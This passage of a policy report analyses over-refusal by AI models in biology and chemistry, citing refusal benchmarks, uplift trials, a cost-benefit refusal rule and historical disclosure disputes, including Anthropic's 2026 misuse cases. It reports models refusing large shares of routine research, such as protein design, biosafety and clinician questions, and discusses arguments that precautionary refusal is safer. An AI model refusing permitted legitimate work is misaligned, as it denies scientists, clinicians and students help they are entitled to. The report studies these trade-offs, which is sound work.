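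The main evidence on trained users comes from AI companies. In trials reported in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists wrote plans for demanding virology work, which graders then scored. The average score was 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant gain. Plans made with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. No one produced a complete protocol. In a separate exercise on a catastrophic scenario, graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

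Opus 4.6 did worse on this measure than the model it replaced, so some of the variation probably reflects who took part or how they worked. The improvement from 5.6 to 4.3 may also be partly luck. Still, a large gain for experts in April fits the results of Anthropic's later crop-protection exercise with Fable 5.1. In August, Anthropic said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else".

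These studies make it harder to treat the Active Site result as reassuring about 2026 models. Together they suggest that AI helps both beginners and experts a lot with planning and finding errors on paper. But none tested whether better plans lead to success in the lab, the step that forecasters misjudged in 2025. MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run larger trials with people, develop new tests with outside groups and commission independent risk assessments.

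### Thresholds and precaution

If experts' estimates of u·H, the expected harm from answering a malicious person, vary as much as their forecasts of an epidemic, they can't support a single refusal threshold. In the invented example from the start, an estimate of u·H 200 times lower would raise the cutoff from about one malicious sender in 1,000 to one in six. People whose forecasts fell in the middle half of the range could defend either cutoff.

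One response is to choose the stricter rule until the evidence improves. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) argued early on that "the cost of failure in pandemic biology is arguably too high to take chances". It recommended removing the most dangerous publications from training data so that models could not learn and disclose their contents. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it applied precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and Fable 5.

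The strongest reason for precaution is that evidence arrives late. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) concluded that the available science did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. It may have been right about the models of the time, but within five months o3 had matched the top virologists on the test. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. A company that waits for a trial to prove danger will always be judging a newer model by evidence about an older one.

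Critics reply that precaution can justify almost any restriction. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a blog post from June 2026, argues that "actual empirical data and careful study" should govern policy, rather than imagined catastrophes. It adds that Chinese models would make any restriction pointless within a year, but a year's delay is worth something if governments use it to require DNA screening. The argument for relying on data is harder to dismiss. Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the Active Site trial, which found no significant benefit for the kind of user Anthropic's 2025 safeguards were meant to stop. The trial was too small to show that those safeguards were unnecessary, but it also gave no positive evidence that they were needed.

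Refusals can also cause deaths by delaying treatments, so a company can't use "better safe than sorry" to decide which mistake is safer. The argument for precaution depends on the worst result of answering being much worse than the worst result of refusing. That is easy to believe for sustained help with a weapon but hard to believe for a question about a blood test.

METR's post distinguishes building safeguards from switching them on. METR argues that companies should build and test classifiers before a trial shows an urgent need, because they take months to develop, and that early use gives developers time to reduce false positives. It accepts that a company might run a somewhat higher risk for a few months between trials if misuse is unlikely, because the company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts when new evidence arrives. This reasoning fails if anyone can download the model's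 weights, since nobody can recall them, or if a single attack in those months would be intolerable.

The post recommends running large trials about twice a year and deciding beforehand which results would make safeguards necessary. A company could also decide beforehand which results would justify loosening safeguards, so that a strict threshold does not stay in place by default. But another trial of the same size might be no more conclusive. By a standard formula, if 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

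The original trial cost $1.9 million. A trial nearly six times as large might cost about $11 million if the cost rose in proportion. The 2025 forecasts imply an extra 1,200 deaths a year, a loss of about $10 billion at the value per death that Righetti used, so even a small improvement in the estimate would justify the expense. According to METR, the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such trials.

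## What over-refusal costs legitimate research

Most of the evidence so far concerns the harm an answer could do. The decision rule also needs B, the value of the answer to a legitimate user, which researchers know much less about. In 2026 three teams published benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts) that measure how often models refuse legitimate biology requests, but not how much value users lose as a result. Some leading models refused more than half of the routine work in these tests, often because a filter blocked the request before the model could process it.

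### How often models refuse legitimate work

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier tests of over-refusal. The first, XSTest, had 250 harmless prompts, and models refused some of them because the wording resembled that of dangerous requests. OR-Bench used 80,000 prompts, and the models with the strictest safety training tended to over-refuse most. In a smaller test on controlled substances, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions, while a Mistral model tried to answer all of them.

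Weidener and colleagues kept the task the same while changing the biological risk, which none of these tests did. They used 141 prompts about protein design, arranged in 47 groups of three. In one group, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the "benign" prompt, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the "borderline" prompt, and a bacterial toxin in the "dual-use" prompt. The researchers assigned these labels by rule, using biosafety levels and official lists of dangerous agents, and did not ask experts whether a refusal would be justified.

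The researchers gave each prompt to 19 models five times in May 2026. Overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. On the benign prompts alone, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% and GPT-5.5 refused 58%, but 13 of the 19 models refused 6% or less. The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had seen one provider refuse routine prompts that another answered in the same week. They have an interest in models that refuse less, though they published the 141 prompts so others can check the results.

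*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI agents, which use software and data files to work through tasks in many steps, refuse research tasks. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that each concealed a hazard. One routine task concerns proteins that bind a cobra toxin, as in antivenom development. Across 16 configurations, each a model paired with the software that runs it as an agent, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Claude Opus models refused most often on both. The companies American Wetware and LatchBio built the benchmark and ran it on LatchBio's platform. Both want agents that can do biotechnology research. They restrict access to most of the tasks, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the routine ones are typical.

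*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) found much less over-refusal. The researchers tested 52 models between April and July 2026 on 542 prompts, 144 of them harmless. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering 76% and Opus 4.7 answering 79%. The researchers work with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that may be inclined to judge more requests dangerous than a company that needs help with research would. Several AI companies helped pay for the benchmark, but according to the researchers, funders had no say in its design or analysis.

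The results differ partly because the benchmarks cover different work. Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the benign protein-design prompts but only 21% of SecureBio's harmless prompts, many of which are short questions about concepts. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the protein-design prompts and at most about 2% of SecureBio's. A student asking such conceptual questions would therefore get far fewer refusals than a protein engineer.

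Kimi K2.6's refusals are harder to explain. It refused 91.5% of the benign protein-design prompts, but in SecureBio's tests it answered at least 98% of the harmless prompts and more than 70% of the high-risk ones. The AI company Reflection got similar results for Kimi when it repeated SecureBio's test on 13 downloadable models for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Kimi's overall refusal rate of 94.6% may therefore be due more to the service through which Weidener's team reached it than to the model. Without Kimi, the highest overall rate would be 90.9%, for Opus 4.7.

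### Refusing often and refusing well

A model that refuses everything stops every attacker but also every vaccine researcher. To see whether models refuse the right requests, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

J is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of the dual-use prompts and 91.5% of the benign ones, so its J was 0.04. Grok 4.20 had the best J, at 0.79, although it ranked only seventh for overall refusals. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, J fell from 0.67 to 0.23 because refusals of benign prompts more than doubled, while both versions refused every dual-use prompt.

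J depends on which requests a model should refuse. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, yet refusing them counts as correct in J. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts with an explicitly harmful aim, which replace the dual-use prompts in the last column of the table.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Harmful refused | J, dual-use | J, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
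| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores poorly at judging risk on the first measure but is among the best on the second. Someone who thinks chatbots should help virologists would use the second measure, but trained attackers may describe their work as legitimate research, and anyone worried about them would have reason to use the first.

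J also weights both kinds of error equally, which the decision rule does not. Suppose, as in the earlier invented case, that 10 in a million requests are malicious, that an answer is worth $10 to a legitimate user, and that answering a malicious request does $10,000 of expected harm. Suppose also that malicious requests are like the 15 harmful prompts and all others are like the benign ones. Grok's mistaken refusals would then cost about 30 cents per request on average, while Llama's answers to malicious requests would do about 10 cents of harm. Llama would be the better choice even though its J is almost zero. Under the public's tenfold weighting, Llama would do about 99 cents of harm and Grok would be better.

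Wintermute and colleagues found that the configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. They interpret this as a sign that the wording of a request triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone can't show that, because it would be 1 even if every configuration distinguished between the two kinds of task and refused hazardous ones exactly twice as often as routine ones.

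Better evidence is that nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Even this partly reflects the study's design, because the experts made the hazardous tasks hard to recognise, while many routine tasks mention pathogens or toxins. The result shows that alarming language can trigger refusals of ordinary work, but not how well the same systems would stop real attackers, who might disguise their requests more or less carefully than the experts did.

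Most of the refusals came from the provider's filter rather than the model's own reasoning. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues also asked models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then caught about 15% to 20% of the hazards, up from 13%. The researchers see promise in this, but GPT-5.5 itself rejected 20% of the routine tasks in one configuration. The extra reasoning seems to have increased both false alarms and correct refusals.

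Stricter safeguards need not increase over-refusal. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models on July 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate for high-risk prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the rate at which it answered harmless prompts had changed by no more than about two percentage points. A more capable model may also be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In early training experiments for the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a model five times larger, trained on the same safety data, refused about half as many harmless requests but answered slightly more harmful ones.

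The July retest also shows how quickly these results go out of date. Over several weeks, GPT-5.5's refusals of high-risk prompts fell by 15 percentage points and Grok 4.20's by 12, though the model names had not changed. None of the three teams tested Fable 5 or its successors, so their results do not cover the broad restrictions of June 2026 or the August revision that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. However, Fable 5 at first sent blocked questions to Opus 4.8, one of the Claude models that refused between 11% and 14% of SecureBio's harmless prompts, so some users may have been refused a second time.

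### Near the boundary

To decide which prompts a model should refuse, SecureBio and its partners, including RAND, first sorted biological subjects into three tiers by their potential for misuse and their importance to science. The top tier has 249 prompts on subjects that could contribute to a catastrophe. The middle tier has 149 on legitimate research that someone could exploit, and the bottom tier has the 144 harmless prompts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand. Each prompt then went through three rounds of expert review, and the reviewers included it only if they agreed.

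Ten of the 24 themes in the bottom tier, including epidemiology, laboratory safety and the history of biological weapons programmes, are close to the boundary with dangerous knowledge. These ten themes account for 23 of the 33 harmless prompts that Sonnet 4.6 usually refused, and 21 of the 28 that Opus 4.7 usually refused. Marshall and colleagues conclude that these models are too strict near the boundary, not that they restrict biology in general.

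That conclusion is a little generous. Each theme has six prompts, so Sonnet 4.6 refused 38% of the 60 prompts near the boundary and 12% of the other 84, including half of those on protein engineering. A biologist who was refused on one ordinary question in eight would probably not consider the problem marginal. Some refusals near the boundary could also make laboratories less safe, since both models refused half the prompts on biosafety and biosecurity.

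The middle tier contains many of the questions that working virologists ask. It covers general methods for engineering viruses, animal models of severe disease and some biosafety paperwork. Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should get answers to these questions, but they count refusal as correct for general users. Their over-refusal figures therefore leave out much of what specialists lose, as does Anthropic's definition of a false positive.

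Refusals also depend on what the user wants to do. In the protein-design tests, Anthropic's four models together refused 10% of the benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure, but 84% of those about designing enzymes. All the prompts concerned human proteins with no known biosecurity risk. Weidener and colleagues think the safeguards respond to how directly someone could use the answer, though they could not rule out that particular words triggered the refusals.

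### Chemistry and toxicology

Comparable evidence for chemistry is thinner. *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) tested 11 models by asking how to make each of 282 molecules. Fifty were harmless, and the rest ranged from banned sports drugs to chemical weapons. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused about 95% of the harmless requests in one format, while DeepSeek V4 Flash answered almost everything. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko work for Onepot AI, which is building an automated chemistry laboratory and could itself use models that answer such questions.

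The test scored each model as √(c·q), where c is the share of harmless requests it answered and q is the share of requests about controlled molecules it refused. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero. Fable 5 scored about 84%, just behind GPT-5.5. At its highest reasoning setting, Fable 5 refused about 94% of the controlled molecules. If that rate held throughout, its score implies that it also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests, so even one of the best models in the test would often have turned away a chemist with an ordinary request.

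Wang and colleagues also asked 800 basic questions about molecules, such as their weight or number of rings. Fable 5 refused 38 of these at its lowest reasoning setting and 75 at its highest. The answers would barely help an attacker, because free software can calculate most of them. When Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the pair outperformed every other model at the higher reasoning settings. In this case, the fallback recovered much of the value lost to refusals.

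There are only scattered examples from toxicology. According to *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 refused to say whether the nerve agent tabun has a smell, while Opus 4.5 and models from five other families answered. The answer is useful to people who design protective equipment or investigate possible exposure.

Over-refusals in chemistry may not cluster near the boundary as they do in biology. *SafeMol* (2026) trained a chemistry model to refuse hazardous requests and found that the model also refused some requests for laboratory procedures involving harmless molecules. Those refusals were not strongly linked to how closely the molecules resembled hazardous ones in the training data. Chemists may therefore struggle to predict which questions a model will refuse.

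### Who bears the cost

Some researchers, including Weidener and colleagues and the blogger at bede.im, complain that refusals are inconsistent as well as too strict. Wintermute and colleagues warn that over-refusal can reduce scientists' trust in AI tools. People who can't predict when a model will refuse may stop relying on it even for questions it would have answered.

Refusals do more damage in automated research, where a single one can end a long job. On benign prompts, Anthropic's models refused 10% of protein structure prediction tasks, 48% of sequence design tasks and 34% of binder design tasks. If a project needed one task of each kind and refusals were independent, it would have about a 31% chance of getting through all three. In practice the same subject would probably trigger refusals at several steps, so more projects might finish, but at these rates no more than 52% could.

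People who work on vaccines and antitoxins probably lose the most from over-refusal, because they study the same pathogens and toxins that an attacker might use. All four Claude models in the protein-design tests refused every dual-use prompt, including the one about a protein that binds a bacterial toxin. Such a protein could be a step towards an antitoxin.

There is very little evidence on how often models refuse harmless questions from clinicians. SecureBio's harmless prompts include six on the symptoms, vaccines and treatments associated with viruses, which is too few to estimate a refusal rate. Sonnet 4.6 usually answered all six, and Opus 4.7 usually refused one. A doctor with a patient waiting may also lose more from a single refusal than a researcher who can try again the next day.

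Students seem to fare better, since most models answer nearly all elementary questions and a textbook can often answer the rest. But students ask many conceptual questions, and Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other companies' to refuse these as well as practical questions.

Scientists outside large institutions may have no colleague to ask when a model refuses. Telling the model about their credentials doesn't seem to help. When Weidener and colleagues added an instruction saying that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work, Sonnet 4.6 refused 62% of benign prompts, up from 42%. This follow-up test used only 12 prompts, so the increase may be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that unverified claims get people more answers. Verified access could help these scientists only if they can prove who they are without a large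 institution's backing.

### From refusals to losses

None of these benchmarks measures delayed treatments, abandoned projects or lost working hours. Marshall and colleagues leave the real-world harm to scientists' work for future research, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges that a high refusal rate does not show how much harm refusing legitimate requests does.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a system refuses 1,000 legitimate questions. If each user finds the answer elsewhere in ten minutes, and their time is worth $60 an hour, B is $10, as in the starting example. But suppose one of the refusals causes a one-day delay in a treatment that would save 1,000 lives a year. About three more people die, and at the $8.75 million per death that Righetti used, the loss is about $24 million, or $24,000 per refused question. If answering a malicious user does $10,000 of expected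 harm, the cutoff rises from about 0.1% in the first case to about 71% in the second. The benchmarks can't show which case is closer to the truth.

B also depends on where else the user can go. A researcher who can get an equally good answer from a less restricted model loses only the time it takes to switch, though an attacker can switch too. A company that measures uplift to attackers against other available tools should measure the benefit to legitimate users the same way, or it will overstate that benefit.

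The harm that refusals prevent is even harder to observe. Hazardous test prompts come from testers, so refusing them prevents no actual attack. Marshall and colleagues count any substantive answer to a high-risk prompt as a failure, even if it is wrong, so their results don't measure how much an attacker would gain. Outside the tests, a company that blocks a question rarely learns whether the user was an attacker, or whether the refusal made an attacker give up.

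Companies could measure part of B by giving a looser classifier to a randomly chosen half of a group of biologists, setting everyone the same harmless project, and comparing how long they took and how good the results were. This would resemble the Active Site trial with beginners, but it would measure the benefits of answering instead of the risks. No comparable experiment exists for H, because nobody can run a trial with real attackers to see how many epidemics they cause.

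## Cases where the three standards give different answers

Officials, scientists and companies have had to decide whether to release knowledge that could save lives or help an attacker. Four disputes, from a 1999 American law on chemical plants to requests that Claude received in 2026, show how expert estimates, public judgment and law can support different decisions. Public judgment is the hardest of the three to establish, because in most of these cases nobody asked the public what it wanted.

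### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants, 1999

In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded by giving Americans a right to know about chemical hazards near their homes. A 1990 law required plants with large stocks of dangerous chemicals to estimate how far their worst possible release could spread and how many people lived within that distance. The Environmental Protection Agency planned to put these analyses online. The FBI and other security agencies objected that a searchable national database would help terrorists choose targets.

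The agency dropped its plan, but anyone could still have requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act and posted it. Congress prevented this in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The act blocked general release for a year and called for assessments of both how much posting the data would raise the risk of terrorism and crime and how much disclosure would encourage plants to become safer. Most plants also had to summarise their worst cases at a public meeting.

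In 2000 the Justice Department concluded that posting the data would make an attack more likely, and the Environmental Protection Agency concluded that disclosure would probably reduce accidents. Both could be right, and an expert who accepted both findings would still have had to estimate the two effects in lives and decide whether a death in an attack should count the same as a death in an accident. A technocrat would probably count them equally, but Slovic's work on dread suggests that many people would not. The plants' neighbours had the strongest claim to decide, but they had reasons to want both openness and secrecy, because they would be the victims of either an accident or an attack.

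The law favoured release in July 1999 but forbade it in August. The final rule, issued a year later, set up at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors who showed identification could read information on ten plants a month, plus those near their home or work, and could take notes but not copies. At that rate, one person would need more than a century to read about all of the roughly 15,000 plants, but someone worried about a local plant could still learn what they needed in an afternoon.

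### Two papers on bird flu, 2011–12

In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and US officials asked a government advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review them.

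Late that year the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. In *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern*, board members Berns and Casadevall (2012) explained that the board considered the potential harm "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefits of full publication. They called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board was mainly concerned about deliberate misuse and less about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work.

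Experts elsewhere disagreed. After a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to consider revised versions of the papers, along with new data and a classified briefing. In March the board voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The US health secretary accepted both recommendations in April.

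NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term, that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that censorship could damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and that surveillance systems were too weak to benefit from it soon. In the decision rule's terms, the two sides disagreed about u, the uplift to an attacker, and B, the benefit to legitimate users. They don't seem to have disagreed about how bad a pandemic would be.

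Berns later gave a more practical reason for the reversal. In *One Study, Two Paths*, he says officials "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for sending the missing details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. The experts therefore changed their recommendation partly because they had lowered their estimate of the hazard and partly because redaction, the middle option, was no longer available.

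The board also favoured open communication of research unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant near-term risk, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. With the second condition, even a panel of scientists accepted a limit that the decision rule doesn't have, because under that rule a large enough B can justify any answer.

The public might well have preferred the first recommendation. Fouchier had described his result as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* describes strongly critical headlines about the work and its publication. But headlines are weak evidence of what most people think, and some of these articles took their objections from biosecurity experts. The board heard from health officials, journal editors and security specialists,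 but not from a sample of citizens. Public concern did affect the research. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that 39 flu researchers, including the papers' main authors, cited the "intense public debate" when they agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days. They ended the pause a year later.

The board had no authority over the journals, so neither recommendation was binding under US law. The Dutch government, however, told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that he could have faced up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines for publishing without one. Slides published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021) describe the licence as the only instrument that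 seemed available.

It was unclear whether the licence rule applied. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* notes that the European law behind it exempts basic scientific research. Fouchier applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier already had his licence, so the courts never settled whether the Dutch requirement was valid. Scientists with similar results could face prison in one country and no legal restriction in another.

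A journal's choice is harder to reverse than a chatbot company's. If one reader in 100,000 is malicious and 100,000 people read a paper, the chance that at least one of them is malicious is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

A company that answers the same question for everyone faces odds similar to a journal's, but it can see who asked and stop answering. This gives it some reason to be more lenient than a journal, if it would notice misuse before an attack.

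### A warning about toxic molecules, 2022

Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory invited the company to a conference on how new technology could affect chemical and biological weapons. While preparing for it, the company's researchers found that their software could also propose toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. In March 2022 Urbina, Ekins and two colleagues published a warning in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, but withheld details that could help someone misuse the work.

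They had not thought about the risk themselves in years of similar work, so they wanted other drug researchers to take it seriously. They also recommended ethics training and tighter control over access to such software. Publishing a general warning while withholding the details resembles OpenAI's safe completions.

Some experts thought the danger was limited because the software only proposed molecules, and an attacker would still have to make one. The chemist Derek Lowe commented that nobody needed a new compound to cause havoc because the known ones were deadly enough. If he was right, publishing everything would have added little to u. But the missing details would also have added little to B for most readers, who could understand the warning without them. A small chance of helping an attacker could therefore justify withholding the details even if it could not justify suppressing the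 warning. The main loss was that other scientists could not fully check the result.

A researcher who followed only the law would have had little reason to withhold anything. US export controls generally exempt published information, so posting all the details might even have been legally safer than sending them privately to a foreign colleague.

The authors and the journal decided to publish without asking the public, whose answer is hard to guess. People who dread chemical weapons might have preferred that the authors say nothing, since attackers also learn from a warning what is possible. But silence would have left legislators and other companies unaware of the problem.

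### Research requests to Claude, 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes five cases from the previous months in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. It withholds the scientists' names, institutions and countries. It says they were working scientists and does not claim that any of them intended harm. None of the five cases involved Fable 5. The table covers four of them.

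| Research | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for gain-of-function work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | The classifier blocked the requests | The work could make the virus more dangerous |
| Grant application for work on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox | Claude Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour | The stated aim was to weaken a virus |
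| Design of molecules based on venoms and toxins (two cases) | The work went ahead largely unimpeded | The classifier was meant to keep known, potentially catastrophic weapons from novices |

The fifth case was close to the subject of Fouchier's paper. A researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical, because it came from some of the company's weakest models.

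Anthropic banned accounts in all five cases, including those whose questions Claude had been allowed to answer. The users were in places where the company does not offer its services, or had reached Claude through someone who broke that restriction. The refusal threshold therefore permitted some requests from people whom the access rule barred from using the model.

#### The chikungunya application

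The chikungunya research could have led to better vaccines or to a more harmful virus. Anthropic was more suspicious because the application came from apparently civilian researchers but the work was to take place at a military institute. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, told the New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company chose caution because missing a malicious project could have severe consequences.

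Experts drew very different conclusions from the same Anthropic report. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed it before publication, saw "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His description goes well beyond what Anthropic claimed. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes a more sceptical biodefence scholar, Gregory Koblentz, who pointed out that all the pathogens in the report were existing public health threats, so studying them was "not suspicious on its own". The US military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops.

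Koblentz said that judging whether research belonged to a weapons programme would require the scientists' publication records, funding and institutional links, as well as other evidence about the country. Scientists who tried to get around Anthropic's access rules might have wanted secrecy, or only the best tools for their careers. An anonymous expert told Gounder that the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers seeking the same help their American and European colleagues already had.

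This criticism weakens the suggestion that Anthropic had found weapons programmes, but it doesn't show that Claude should have written the chikungunya application. Under the starting estimates in the earlier invented example, a 1% chance of malice is enough to justify refusal, and Koblentz did not claim the chance was lower. A technocrat could therefore agree with him about the evidence and still refuse.

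The law probably did not require a refusal, because the US statute on weapons information depends on intent or knowledge that Anthropic could not establish. But the US government might not have paid for similar work after it suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in 2025. An elected government's refusal to fund research is some evidence of public caution, but it does not show that voters want chatbots to refuse to discuss that research.

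#### The orthopoxvirus application

Claude helped with the orthopoxvirus application because its stated aim was to understand how the viruses evade immune defences and to weaken one. Anthropic admits that the same knowledge could help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen that ability. An expert estimate would therefore depend on how much the application added to what the laboratory already knew, but the report does not include that information. Again, there is no obvious legal reason to refuse.

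Public judgment would probably depend on who described the project. Gounder, a physician, wrote that the researcher wanted to alter the viruses "so they could better dodge immune defenses", nearly the opposite of Anthropic's account. A pollster who used that wording would probably find much more support for a refusal than one who asked about weakening a relative of smallpox. If a physician can misread the aim of a project in a published report, a short survey question is unlikely to produce a reliable answer.

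#### The venom and toxin projects

In one case, a researcher looked for painkillers and antidepressants among molecules based on animal venoms. In the other, a researcher redesigned several toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes, under a national research programme. Both projects could have produced medicines or poisons. The second researcher asked Claude to keep some of the toxins' identities vague in progress reports, which could suggest secrecy about a weapon or ordinary caution about unpublished results.

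Expert estimates could favour answering this request even if they favoured refusing the chikungunya request, because toxins do not spread from person to person. If the chance of malice were 5% for both requests, and the cutoffs were those in the earlier invented example (0.1% for the larger potential harm and 9% for the smaller), the company should refuse the chikungunya request and answer this one.

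The law might have been stricter than the classifier. Anthropic says some of the possible harmful compounds derive from toxins on the control list of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export rules on chemical and biological materials. Giving a foreign user unpublished technical information about making such a toxin could require a licence. Outsiders don't know the country or the content of the answers, so they can't tell whether one was needed here.

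The public might see these projects as either poison research or drug research. Gounder notes that GLP-1 drugs, now widely used for diabetes and weight loss, came from research on Gila monster venom. People who know this may be more willing to let a model help, but no survey has tested it.

#### What a classifier cannot tell

Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that, where nobody can reliably identify a user's intent, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". The decision rule supports a version of this claim. Suppose that legitimate and malicious requests look exactly alike, and that a classifier refuses a share r of them. The net gain from refusing is

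r·(p·u·H − (1−p)·B)

The company does best by refusing every request if the part in brackets is positive, and by answering them all if it is negative. Adjusting the classifier to refuse half of them would not help, because it would lose half the benefit to prevent half the harm.

The claim is too strong for cases where a partial answer is enough. A partial answer probably would not have helped the toxin researchers much, though, since they wanted detailed technical work. The other way to do better is to learn more about the user, which changes p. Anthropic therefore argues for offering its most advanced biology capabilities only to users it trusts.

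Even honest users may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A conversation with one of them might have contained no sign of malice, because the scientist had none. Here p has to reflect the institution as well as the user.

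Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five published cases are the ones it considered most notable, so they are weak evidence of how often such users pose a danger.

Refusals may also have prevented less harm than the cases suggest. Some blocked users turned to less restricted models, and Gounder points out that Anthropic did not say whether those models answered. Anthropic also found that Claude later helped edit documents from the chikungunya research, so the original block did not end Claude's involvement.

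Critics also objected to Anthropic judging its own evidence. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes a social media user who complained that nobody could verify the company's claims. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the names, since publishing them could harm scientists who had done nothing wrong, but without them outsiders can't check whether the company blocked the right people.

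Others thought Anthropic had acted well but should not have been acting alone. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited it with catching and publishing the cases, but called it bad news that these efforts were voluntary. He told Axios that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks (Bettelheim and Owens 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Congressman Greg Casar similarly complained to Common Dreams that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

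### Facts, values and authority

The standards gave different answers for different reasons in each case.

| Case | Main uncertainty about facts | Main conflict of values | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | How much posting data would help attackers or prevent accidents | The right to know against protection from attack | Congress and federal agencies |
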